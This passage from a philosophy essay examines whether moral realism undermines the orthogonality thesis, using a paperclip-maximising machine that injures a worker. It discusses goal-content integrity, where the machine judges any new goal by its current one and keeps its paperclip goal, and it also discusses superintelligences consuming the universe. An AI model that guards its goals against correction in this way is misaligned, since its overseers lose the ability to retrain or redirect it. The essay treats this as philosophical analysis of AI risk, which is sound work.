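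Williams's first premise suggests an explanation. If reasons are things that someone could act on, only something capable of acting for reasons can have them. A thermostat cannot do this. When the temperature drops, a contact closes and the boiler starts, but the thermostat never takes anything to count in favour of heating the room. The paperclip machine does something much more like reasoning. When it learns that a steel supplier has gone bankrupt, it gives up its plan, compares several others and picks one because of what it expects to happen. It can also discover that it made a bad choice last week and work out why, whereas a thermostat cannot find out that it has failed.

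That shows that the machine can respond to evidence and to facts about means. It does not follow that it can respond to the worth of an end, and whether it needs to depends on how one states the condition:

| For a reason to hold for an agent, the agent must be able to | Thermostat | Paperclip machine |
|---|---|---|
| respond to some reasons | Fails | Passes |
| respond to this reason, given its present motivations | Fails | Fails |
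| respond to this reason, whatever its present motivations | Fails | Depends on how it works |

The requirement to respond from present motivations is Williams's internalism again, and a realist has good grounds for rejecting it, because it would let people lose their reasons by becoming worse. Parfit imagines an SS officer whose oath to Hitler has made him incapable of disobedience, so he obeys an order to slaughter civilians. Parfit says that the officer acts very wrongly, but allows that if someone couldn't act differently, or couldn't even try, that may undermine the claim that he ought to. Still, it would be strange if the officer's devotion to Hitler removed every reason he had to spare the civilians. A man who cannot swim has no reason to jump into a river after a drowning child, because he would not save her, but the officer could lower his rifle and the machine could open the press.

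Requiring only that an agent can respond to some reasons seems too weak. A cat that plays with an injured mouse can learn which cupboard holds the food and go there because it wants to eat. If learning where the food is counts as responding to evidence, the cat meets the requirement. But few people would say that it has a reason to put the mouse out of its misery. The cat apparently cannot ask whether its game is worth the mouse's suffering, so it cannot get the answer wrong.

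The most plausible condition is therefore that a reason holds for an agent if the agent could treat the relevant fact as bearing on what to do, even if its present motivations give it no interest in doing so. If the machine can ask what there is reason to do, and can consider the worker's agony when it answers, the reason holds for it even if it always gives the wrong answer. If its design lets only the number of paperclips count for or against an option, it has no reason to open the press, just as a cat would have none, however clever. The worker's agony would still be bad, and anyone else who could open the press would have a reason to do so. A very intelligent machine could have either design, so intelligence alone doesn't determine whether the reason holds for it.

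Suppose that the machine does meet the condition and never changes. A realist who calls it mistaken means that it fails to respond to a reason that it has. She would not say this about the thermostat, which only causes something bad. The machine may still have counted its paperclips correctly and understood the worker's injury. It may not be irrational either, since Parfit ties rationality to what an agent believes, and the machine may not believe that the worker's agony gives it a reason. A realist can therefore agree with Williams that the charge of irrationality may be bluff.

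Someone who will never accept that the earth is round is still mistaken. If there are truths about reasons, the machine is likewise mistaken, even if it will never care about them. If there are no such truths, calling the machine mistaken only expresses how people feel about it, as calling it cruel would. In both cases, someone still has to cut the power to protect the worker.

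## Whether knowing what is good would move a superintelligence

Nobody would have to cut the power if the paperclip machine opened the press by itself as soon as it understood that agony is bad. Some people expect very intelligent machines to behave in this way. Their optimistic argument goes roughly like this:

1. There are truths about what is good or bad in itself.
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
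3. Anyone who knows that something is good in itself has some motivation to pursue it, and anyone who knows that something is bad in itself has some motivation to prevent it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would prevail over any others that conflicted with it.
5. So a superintelligence would pursue what is good and prevent what is bad.

It is uncertain whether a machine could learn such truths. If it could, the argument would then depend on premise 3, that knowledge of the good motivates, and on premise 4, that this motivation would prevail. A smoker who knows that cigarettes are killing him usually has some wish to stop, but he may still light another.

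*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, argues that if there are moral truths, superintelligent agents will probably be moral. Its reasoning is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing an act is wrong is a good motive for not doing it. The author admits that other motives could outweigh this one, and that the argument fails if moral beliefs have no general connection with motivation. Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument in 2023, which *implications of moral realism on ai safety* builds on. Bentham's Bulldog compares the paperclip maximiser to Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and argues that a mind vastly cleverer than any human would see that paperclips are not worth pursuing, just as it would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a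 pain is.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths with theorems. A correct proof gives the same result for a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial. So if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will come to share moral values. But she also holds that people can recognise an obligation without being forced to fulfil it. They can break moral laws, unlike laws of physics, and we can blame them only because they can. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that an AI able to track moral truth would depart from human values only where those values are mistaken. If moral agents are free to do wrong, a machine could know what it ought to do and decide against it.

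*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström 2018) considers moral realism as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) presents the challenge as the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be moral if objective moral truths exist, they are knowable, and moral judgements necessarily motivate. Häggström does not assert that all these conditions hold, and he calls the criticisms he discusses "far from conclusive". His later Moral Realism Tall Order requires that knowing the moral truth compel an agent to act on it, which combines premises 3 and 4.

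Even if every premise is true, the conclusion may be bad for human beings. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence that acted on this would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second, and human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggested that designers who still had some control over the machine's values could compromise by devoting almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for people. But a machine that cared only about total pleasure would not spare the Milky Way for people's sake, because converting it too would produce more pleasure.

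### Whether a belief can move anyone by itself

Someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection will take it only if she wants to be cured or thinks she ought to treat the infection. According to the Humean theory of motivation, all beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, move people only in combination with a desire. If this theory is true, the paperclip machine could believe that the worker's agony is bad without being motivated to intervene at the press, unless it already wanted to prevent bad things.

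The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) says this view is still dominant and sets out its most sophisticated defence, based on what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs aim to fit the world, while desires aim to make the world fit them. If a woman believes her kettle is full and finds it empty, she should give up the belief. If she wants it to be full and finds it empty, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she can fill the kettle. A single state that was both a belief and a desire would apparently have to change to fit the facts and persist despite them at the same time.

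Margaret Little has answered that a state can have both directions of fit if they concern different propositions. A good person might believe that someone's agony ought to stop and, in the same state of mind, want it to stop. The belief is meant to fit the truth about what ought to happen, and the desire is meant to change what is happening, so there is no contradiction. Even if such states are possible, it doesn't follow that everyone who has the belief also has the desire, and a machine might have only the belief.

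Opponents of the Humean theory also appeal to cases in which belief seems to come before desire. Russ Shafer-Landau describes a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, although she doesn't. She enrols in law school, finds the work dull, and leaves after a summer of carpentry shows her what she really loves. A false belief about her own desires seems to best explain why she enrolled. A Humean can reply that she wanted to please her parents, or wanted a lawyer's pay. Humans want so many things that such a reply is always available, so these cases settle very little. The woman moved by a belief about her desires also had many other desires, unlike the paperclip machine, which wants only paperclips.

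Rejecting the Humean theory would only partly help the optimist. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon all hold that people can act on moral beliefs without any prior desire that explains the action. But even if moral beliefs can give humans new motives, it doesn't follow that they would do so in every possible mind.

### The amoralist

Judgement internalism is the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Internalists think the motivation is part of what it is to make such a judgement, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. Externalists think the motivation, however common, comes from something else about the person.

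Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing to how reliably people's motives follow their moral judgements. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins the protests outside a clinic, but Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is good and strong-willed. Internalists can explain this easily, because on their view her motives change with her judgement. Externalists have to add a desire that connects the two, and Smith thinks it could only be a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this desire a fetish, because a good person motivated by it would help her friends because helping is right, and would care about them only derivatively.

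Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, replies that wanting to be moral includes caring about what is honest, fair and kind. A person may begin to help someone because she wants to be moral and go on helping because she has come to care about him. David Copp adds that someone can want to do what is right and also care directly about the people she loves. These replies seem to show that externalists can explain Jones's behaviour too. If the replies are right, though, Jones stopped protesting partly because of desires that came from her nature and upbringing, and a machine may have had nothing like either.

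The main test case is the amoralist, who appears to understand moral claims fully but is unmoved by them. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists use examples from everyday life, such as psychopaths and people with depression. Internalists usually deny that anyone really fits the description. For example, an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong". R. M. Hare called this an inverted-commas use of the word, because the criminal means only that other people call acts like his wrong.

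That seems right about the criminal, but it is harder to believe about a depressed woman who knows that she ought to visit her sick brother and cannot make herself want to go. She may have believed this last month too, when she was well and visited him every day. It would be odd to say that she no longer thinks she ought to go, since she may blame herself for not going.

Many internalists therefore accept only a conditional version: someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she meets a further condition. Some internalists say she must be psychologically normal, and others say she must be practically rational. The depressed woman is not a counterexample if her illness means she doesn't meet the condition.

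Neither condition helps the optimist much. The paperclip machine is not a normal human being, so a claim limited to normal human beings doesn't cover it. If "rational" means good at choosing means, the machine is extremely rational, but so are some amoralists, and the conditional claim therefore looks false. If being rational requires being moved by one's own judgements about what there is reason to do, the claim is true almost by definition, but the optimist then has to show that a superintelligence would be rational in this demanding sense.

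### What the unmoved machine knows

Dung grants the optimist the strongest kind of internalism, with no conditions, and argues that it still does not help. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong, explains why better than any philosopher, and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Strong internalists can accept that this could happen, as long as they deny that the machine sincerely judged killing to be wrong. On their view, it used the words without meaning them or lacked the concept, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

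The same goes for human amoralists. An internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on kindness yet feel no inclination to be kind. She denies only that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements.

Dung's point reveals an ambiguity in the optimistic argument, because "know" can require more or less:

| What knowing that agony is bad requires | Would a superintelligence have this knowledge? | Would the knowledge motivate? |
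|---|---|---|
| Giving correct answers and good arguments about agony | Very probably | Not necessarily |
| Doing this and also being moved by agony | Only if it has the motive | Yes, by definition |

The argument works only if premises 2 and 3 are both true on the same reading. Premise 2 is plausible on the less demanding reading, but premise 3 is doubtful. On the more demanding reading, premise 3 is certain, but high intelligence no longer gives much support to premise 2.

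However, Dung assumes that whatever the amoralist lacks has nothing to do with intelligence, and some philosophers would deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, associated with McDowell and Little, that moral beliefs necessarily motivate only when they are part of a full understanding of a situation and of how to live. Anyone unmoved has therefore missed something. A good nurse and a bored one may both know that a patient is in pain, but on this view the good nurse sees the pain in a way that the bored one does not. If the bored nurse's failure is one of understanding, one might expect a superintelligence to be free of it.

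But the failure need not affect anything else the machine does. It can already predict what the worker will scream, how long her arm will take to heal and what her lawyer will say. If there is a further way of seeing her agony that necessarily brings concern, the machine could lack it without making any false predictions or bad plans. If someone insists that a machine without this insight is not truly superintelligent, the optimistic argument would not apply to machines that merely reason and plan better than any human, which are the ones people worry about.

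Dung reports how common the views in question are among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. In the PhilPapers survey of 2020, 65.35% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41.18% internalism and 44.80% externalism. Multiplying the first two figures suggests that about 27% accept both realism and internalism, but this would be correct only if the two views were unrelated. If the same people answered both questions, the share who accept both could be anything from

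65.35 + 41.18 − 100 = 6.53%

to 41.18%. Dung cautions that the views are correlated, and thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The true share is then probably below 27%. Many of the internalists will also accept only a conditional version, so few metaethicists seem to hold the combination of views that the optimistic argument requires. That is weak evidence against the argument, since a minority can be right.

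### Mackie and the philosopher-kings

J. L. Mackie used a premise much like the optimist's to argue *against* realism. In 1977 he wrote that Plato's Form of the Good shows what objective values would have to be like. The philosopher-kings in Plato's *Republic* can have unchecked power because they know the Good, and knowing it is enough to make them pursue it, whatever else they may want. Mackie thought any objective good would have to motivate people in this way, because it would have "to-be-pursuedness" somehow built into it. He believed that nothing has this property but that people who make moral judgements claim that some things do, so he concluded that all such judgements are false.

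Plato trusted philosophers with unchecked power because he thought that knowing the good would move them to pursue it. An optimist would trust a superintelligence for the same reason. The optimist agrees with Mackie that objective values would motivate anyone who knew them but, unlike Mackie, believes they exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* describes two readings of Mackie's account. His remarks about Plato suggest that recognising an objective value would *cause* people to be motivated. But he also mentions Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher who believed that certain acts are fitting in certain situations, so that a situation might have a demand for an act built into it. A demand can exist without causing anything, as when tax laws demand payment from people who never pay. The encyclopedia suggests this second reading is arguably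 more charitable to Mackie.

Realists can accept that agony gives rise to a demand of this kind and deny that the demand moves everyone who knows about it. A person may grasp a moral truth but be too weak-willed to act on it, or may have a settled character that keeps it from affecting her. Mackie found it incredible that knowing the good would override every other motive, but almost no philosopher now thinks it would, so almost no realist has to defend that claim.

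Parfit has a particularly clear reason to reject Mackie's demand, since he holds that people can have normative reasons without being motivated by them. He can add that an agent is not fully rational if it believes it has a decisive reason to do something but has no motivation to do it. This conditional kind of internalism does not imply that agents who are not rational in Parfit's sense would be motivated by their beliefs about reasons.

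The terms "internalism" and "externalism" became standard only after Moore and Ross had written their main works, but those works suggest their positions. Moore's account of goodness in *Ethics* implies that the machine's judgement that agony is bad is not even partly about what the machine wants. Moore could still have held that such judgements always come with some motivation, but his account does not require this.

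In *The Right and the Good*, Ross counts the desire to do one's duty among the virtuous motives, and he never suggests that the people in his imagined world of bad motives must be ignorant of their duties. So he seems to treat caring about duty as distinct from knowing what it is. This fits externalism best, though it doesn't rule out that anyone who recognises a duty feels at least a faint desire to do it. Neither philosopher gives the optimist a motive that would be sure to prevail over others.

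Korsgaard answered Mackie differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that the world does contain things that can tell us what to do and make us do it, namely people and other animals. The worker can shout at the machine to open the press, and nearly any human who heard her would be moved. The machine hears the same shout, so if it stays unmoved, the difference must lie in the machine.

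### How a superintelligence could stay unmoved

Bostrom thinks the Humean theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis does not depend on it. He describes several ways in which a very intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs make it want. Häggström suggests that one of the closest human approximations to a paperclip maximiser is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. Such a man may be ashamed while he does it. If so, his knowledge that stealing from her is wrong does motivate him, but less strongly than his craving for heroin.

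Whether the machine acts well would depend on how strong its moral motive is. Suppose it recognises the worker's agony, and this makes opening the press worth 50 paperclips to it. If opening the press means losing only ten paperclips, the machine will open it. But if freeing her meant stopping the whole factory for a minute and losing 1,000 paperclips, the machine would leave her there. Premise 3 would be true of this machine, yet she would still be in danger whenever protecting her meant losing more than 50 paperclips. Premise 4 requires the machine to care about each good roughly in proportion to its real importance, or at least enough to outweigh anything else it wants. No ordinary form of internalism implies this, because internalists allow the motivation to be very weak.

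Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have overcome strong evolved instincts by reflecting on them. That is true, but evolution also gave people sympathy, shame and a wish to justify themselves to others, and reflection could draw on these. A machine with one overwhelming desire would have nothing similar to draw on.

Bostrom next suggests that a machine might be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs, which would make premise 2 false. He also suggests that a machine might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. An engineer could describe such a machine as a process that reliably steers the world towards some outcome, but it would have no beliefs to motivate it. This possibility limits the optimistic argument more than the others do, because internalism is about judgements and such a machine would make none.

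Finally, Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. He says the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent might plan flawlessly yet lack some faculty it needs to comprehend those facts. He makes the same point with Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says the man need not be *unintelligent*, because he may be excellent at predicting events and finding means to his strange ends. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for that skill because he wants to know what different kinds of machine would do, and a machine can be powerful even if it fails every test of full rationality.

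Bentham's Bulldog objects that means-ends reasoning is just one part of reasoning, so we have no more reason to expect a superintelligence to be rational only about means than to expect it to be rational about everything except black holes. But mistakes about black holes would eventually make some of a machine's plans fail, so they should disappear as machines become more capable. Greater capability need not remove indifference to the worker's agony, because that indifference would not make any of the machine's plans fail.

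Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that are too complicated to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. To deny this thesis, he argues, one has to name a goal that no efficient agent could have. It would follow that no training or evolution could produce an agent with that goal, and that a wealthy society of engineers could not build one even in a million years. Armstrong imagines that a powerful being promises these engineers great rewards if they succeed and destruction if they fail, and removes any moral objection by assuring them that nobody will ever run the program. It is very hard to believe that they would have to fail merely because the goal was bad.

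This is a good argument about what is possible, but the optimist can fall back on a claim about what is likely. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* accepts that its argument does not refute the claim that an efficient paperclip maximiser is among the possible designs. The practical question is whether the machines people build would be like that, which depends on how they build them.

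Human examples give little guidance on whether moral knowledge motivates. Armstrong lists eminent scientists of every moral type, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and includes two Nazis, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard. By contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has claimed that the academics who supported Hitler were mostly second-rate and resented their betters, though Lenard, who won a Nobel Prize, would be an exception. But a Nazi scientist who believed his cause was just lacked moral knowledge, so his conduct does not show whether having it would have changed what he did.

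### Whether to adopt a better goal

Suppose that the worker's lawyer, who has given up on the courts, tries to persuade the machine to change its final goal from making paperclips to preventing suffering. It listens, understands every word and works out what would happen in each case:

| | Paperclips made | Serious injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 10,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Adopt the new goal | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

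As in Häggström's example about ecosystems, the machine judges both goals by the one it has now. Let *P*(*g*) be the number of paperclips it expects if it has goal *g* from tomorrow. It chooses the goal for which *P*(*g*) is highest, and since

*P*(paperclips) = 10¹⁰ and *P*(preventing suffering) = 10⁷,

it keeps the goal it has. The second column of the table is accurate, and the machine may know that the injuries matter more than the paperclips. But nothing in the second column enters the comparison.

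Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to protect its present final goals "goal-content integrity". The agent has a reason to protect them because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. People sometimes reason the same way. If someone offered a father a pill that would make him stop loving his children and be perfectly content collecting stamps, he would refuse it. He would not miss his children after taking it, but he judges the pill by what he cares about now.

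Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent would change its goals on purpose. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others inspect that goal, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals to satisfy others who have preferences about them. It might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. In these cases the agent usually changes its goals because doing so serves what it already wants, regardless of whether the new goals are better.

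*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis is that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in *every* environment, and the weak thesis is that they are compatible in *some* environment. The paper's counterexample to the strong thesis is a machine that may have to give up its goal because a stronger machine threatens it. This doesn't refute the weak thesis. It also doesn't support the optimist, because a threat could just as easily push a kind machine towards a cruel goal.

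A more promising exception that Bostrom gives is an agent that already has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion. That goal would give it a reason to listen to the lawyer. The paperclip machine has no such goal, and on this account the lawyer cannot give it one by argument.

The whole calculation assumes that the machine's present final goal governs everything it does, including its choice of goals. According to Dung, defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold a general version of this assumption, that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to the goals the system already has. That is close to the Humean theory of motivation, and a realist who thinks that beliefs about value can create new motives will reject it. She can say that the machine might come to see that agony matters and paperclips do not, and that this could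 change what it wants whether or not the change serves its old goal. People sometimes give up an ambition without asking whether doing so would serve it, as when a man who has worked for years to become famous concludes that fame is not worth having.

Häggström faced this objection when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and switch to a better goal. He first answered that if it did, its goal could never have been to maximise paperclips, and must instead have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". But by this reasoning nobody could ever discover that an agent had changed its final goal for a better one, because every change would count as proof that the old goal was not final. Häggström later admitted that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that agents can have stable final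 goals of this kind, which is what he was supposed to be defending.

Dung offers two explanations of why people revise their final goals and a superintelligence might not. The first is that people's real final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to square with hunger strikers, who sometimes starve to death for a cause. They still want food, but they act on something they judge more important, and the optimist hopes a superintelligence would do the same. The second explanation is that humans and AI systems may differ in whether reasoning shapes their final goals. This is more plausible, and it makes the answer depend on how a particular system works.

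Scanlon distinguishes attitudes that depend on a judgment of worth from those that don't. A desire for fame tends to weaken when someone stops thinking that fame is worth having, but a dislike of liquorice depends on no such thought. To know whether the lawyer could change the machine's aims, we would have to find out which kind of attitude its attachment to paperclips resembles. If it is like the desire for fame, he could convince the machine that paperclips are not worth having, and its interest in them might fade, even though it would have predicted the day before that this would be a disaster for paperclip production. If the attachment is a rule that ranks every option by the number of paperclips, the lawyer has no thought about worth to correct. Even his best argument would then only give the machine information about lawyers, without changing how it ranks its options.

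A realist who rejects the assumption has therefore shown only that a superintelligence *could* change its goal because it saw that another was better, not that it would. She also cannot reject the assumption for a machine that does rank options by a fixed rule, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI cannot exist in practice, because nobody could compute what it should do, but Armstrong points out that it works equally well with any reward signal. Nothing in its design would let a discovery about value replace that signal.

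A superintelligence's final goal might also change without always ending up at the truth. Häggström, following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, pictures the goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals as the machine reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it always comes to rest at the goal that morality prescribes if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might instead be a few dozen resting places, some good and some terrible, and where a machine ended up would depend on where it started. Reflection would then improve some machines' goals and make others worse, and designers would need to know which starting points lead where.

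## Agents disposed to respond to what is good

One promising starting point would be a machine that tends to be moved by whatever it finds worth pursuing. A valid proof convinces only people who tend to accept what follows from their beliefs, and the badness of agony may similarly move only agents already disposed to respond to it. A realist can accept this and still hold that some things are good whether or not anyone responds to them, though she gives up the hope that everyone who learns what is good will pursue it.

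### Responding to apparent reasons

Parfit describes such a disposition in *On What Matters*. A person has an apparent reason when she believes something that would give her a reason if it were true, and Parfit thinks that being rational consists largely in responding to apparent reasons. The man who jumps into a canal because he wrongly believes his hotel is on fire is rational in this sense, although Parfit thinks he has no reason to jump. An agent can also be disposed to respond to some reasons but not others, like the man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday.

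Parfit's definition doesn't mention beliefs about reasons, so the paperclip machine's belief that its press is causing agony is enough to give it an apparent reason to open the press, if reasons hold for the machine at all. By this definition, the machine is less than fully rational if it stays unmoved. Scanlon's standard is easier to meet. He calls people irrational only when their attitudes conflict with their own judgements about reasons, so a machine that sincerely judged the worker's agony to be no reason could ignore her without being irrational. A machine that judged her agony to be a strong reason and still felt nothing would be irrational. The first of these two machines needs better beliefs about value, but they would not help the second.

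### Is the disposition a desire?

A Humean will say that this disposition is just another desire. On a common Humean account, wanting something is, roughly, being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. An agent disposed to do what it believes to be good therefore wants to do good. On this view, the difference between a kind nurse and the paperclip machine is just that the nurse has this desire and the machine doesn't.

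Scanlon disagrees. He thinks that when a rational person judges that she has a compelling reason to do something, she normally forms the intention to do it, and that the judgement is enough to explain the intention. Belief seems to work the same way. A juror who learns that the defendant's fingerprints are on the gun comes to believe that he held it, and she doesn't seem to need a desire to believe what the evidence supports.

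The Humean theory itself needs at least one disposition that is not a desire. A man who wants tea and believes that he must fill the kettle will normally fill it. If he also needed a desire to take the means to his ends, he would need another desire to connect that one with the kettle, and so on indefinitely. At some point he must be disposed to act on what he wants and believes, without a further desire to do so. Humeans therefore can't object to all such dispositions, but they can say that one is enough and that a theory with one is simpler than a theory with two.

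An ordinary desire to do good would have to compete with the paperclip machine's desire for paperclips. Judgements of worth that governed all the machine's desires would not face this competition, so the second design sounds safer, provided that the machine judges well. But engineers could presumably build either design, and calling the second "rational" does not make a machine that plans well any more likely to have it.

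### Wanting the good and wanting people not to suffer

An agent can want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, or it can care directly about particular goods, such as relief from pain. Two nurses may sit up all night with a frightened patient, one because she wants to do good and believes this is how to do it, the other because she wants the patient to be less afraid.

Michael Smith's charge of fetishism applies to the first nurse. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that morality permits people to save their wives, Williams says he has had one thought too many, because his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. Smith thinks that someone whose only moral motive is to do what is right has the same fault in everything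 she does. If someone convinced the first nurse that goodness consisted in tidy records, she would leave the bedside to work on the filing.

The objection is fair against someone who has no other moral motive, but, as Copp pointed out, people can have both kinds. The general motive doesn't seem to be a fetish when it serves as a backup, as it often does, or when it helps someone who is uncertain what to do. A husband who has nursed his sick wife for years may find one week that he feels nothing for her, and his wish to do right by her may keep him there until his affection returns. A woman deciding whether her confused mother should move into a care home wants her mother to be both safe and independent, and these concerns favor different choices. Wanting to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, keeps her thinking when either concern alone would have settled the question.

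A machine may lack such affections. If its designers gave it only the desire to do whatever is good, Smith's description would fit it exactly.

### Acting on mistaken beliefs about value

The two kinds of motive go wrong in different circumstances. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Huck's beliefs about right and wrong come from a slave-owning society, and his affection for Jim leads him to act better than he thinks he should. If he had wanted above all to do whatever was right, he would have handed Jim over. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to a good reason, Jim's humanity, without recognising it as one.

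But direct concern for a particular good does not always correct a mistake. Imagine two machines that give morphine in a hospice:

| What the machine concludes | Wants to do whatever is good | Wants only to relieve pain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly, that suffering ennobles the dying | Withholds the morphine | Gives the morphine |
| Rightly, that a man may choose pain in order to be awake when his daughter comes | Lets him stay awake | Sedates him |

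The first machine acts only as well as it reasons about value, while the second acts only as well as its designers reasoned when they chose its goal, because nothing it later learns about value will change what it does. Giving a machine both motives would help in the first case, because a machine that cared about patients would resist an argument for letting them suffer. But the same concern could make it resist the true conclusion about the man and his daughter. Designers would have to decide how strong an argument must be to override what the machine already cares about, and that depends on whether they trust their own values more than the machine's reasoning.

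### Telling an AI to do what is right

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers building an AI with the goal of doing what is morally right, and relying on its superior intelligence to work out which acts are right. The AI could learn what "morally right" means the way it learns the rest of human language, and then look for acts that fit the description.

Bostrom compares this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky's proposal requires designers to decide whose wishes count and how far people must agree before the AI acts. Designers of an AI that aimed at what is morally right would not need to settle these questions, and the AI would do what is right even if humanity's improved wishes turned out to be vile. For example, it would not help people who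 still wanted to enslave some group after thinking for a thousand years, though an AI guided by their wishes might help them.

This AI would have the motive that Smith calls a fetish, and it would share the weakness of the first hospice machine. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what "right" means, and Bostrom warns that designers who chose a wrong account of it could bring about something morally terrible. Even if the AI's account were correct, morality might require far more of people than they would accept. Bostrom therefore suggests a milder version, in which the AI considers only morally permissible acts and picks the one that humanity's improved wishes favour. This leaves people a choice only if more than one act is permissible. If the only permissible act is always the one that produces the most good, as Moore believed, the two versions recommend the same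 act.

OpenAI has chosen almost the opposite approach for its current models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the company's public description of how its models should behave. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models are supposed to follow a ranked set of instructions from the company, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. It also holds that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another.

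In principle, the first of these grounds would not apply to Bostrom's AI, because it would look for the moral truth instead of adopting the company's opinions. A realist will dispute the second ground if it means that such questions have no right answers, but she can still accept the policy. If there is a right answer that nobody can yet check, she has good reason not to let a machine act on its own answer without supervision.

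### An AI that finds nothing to pursue

Bostrom's proposal also assumes that there is a moral truth to find. One critic of realism wrote an online dialogue to discourage people from staking everything on that assumption even when it looks almost certainly false. In it, a realist called Bob has built a safe and helpful superintelligence and asks it to do the most good. The AI asks whether he means what he would come to value given plenty of time and good advice. Bob says no, because he might be biased. He wants it to do what is truly good, in a sense he cannot express in other terms. The AI answers that "truly good" in this sense does not refer to anything definite enough to act on.

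When Bob appeals to Parfit, the AI replies that a claim everyone accepts, such as that people have a reason to avoid agony, may only describe what people already want. It adds that if Bob instead offers a claim that thoughtful people dispute, such as that there is a reason to create new happy people, he has not explained what it would mean for one side to be right.

A realist can answer both halves of this. She says that the worker's agony gives the paperclip machine a reason to open the press, even though the machine doesn't care. Her claim about agony therefore goes beyond what people want, and it is plainly not a description of the machine's wishes, though whether the word "reason" still has enough content in such a case is a serious question. As for disputed claims, people can disagree about a question without knowing how to settle it. Those who think there is a reason to create happy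 people and those who deny it understand one another well enough to see that they would vote differently on a plan to settle other planets. The realist also need not accept the AI's verdict as evidence, because a sceptic about realism wrote what the AI says.

She can also challenge the AI about its own reasoning. When Bob asks how far he should distrust it, the AI says it can't tell him, because it has only its own standards for judging arguments. It finds irreducible facts about how to reason just as incomprehensible as irreducible facts about what is good. It can therefore predict what would persuade Bob, but it can't say that he ought to be persuaded, except by somebody's standards. Some antirealists will accept that, but a realist will see it as a serious objection to rejecting reasons for action.

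These answers defend the meaning of Bob's request, but not his attitude. The AI estimates a 0.2% chance that it is wrong about this in a way that would matter to a fully informed Bob. Bob is relieved that the figure is so high and wants the AI to act on that chance, even though it warns him that its enquiries would use up most of the universe's resources. When it asks about the other 99.8%, he says he doesn't think he cares what happens in those cases. This is the fetish that Smith described. Someone who also wanted people not to suffer would still have something to ask for if realism were false.

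Bostrom anticipated the problem and suggested telling the AI that if it finds it sufficiently likely that there are no suitable moral truths, it should follow humanity's improved wishes or shut itself down. Given this instruction, Bob's AI would have stopped looking for irreducible value long before it used up the universe in the search.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

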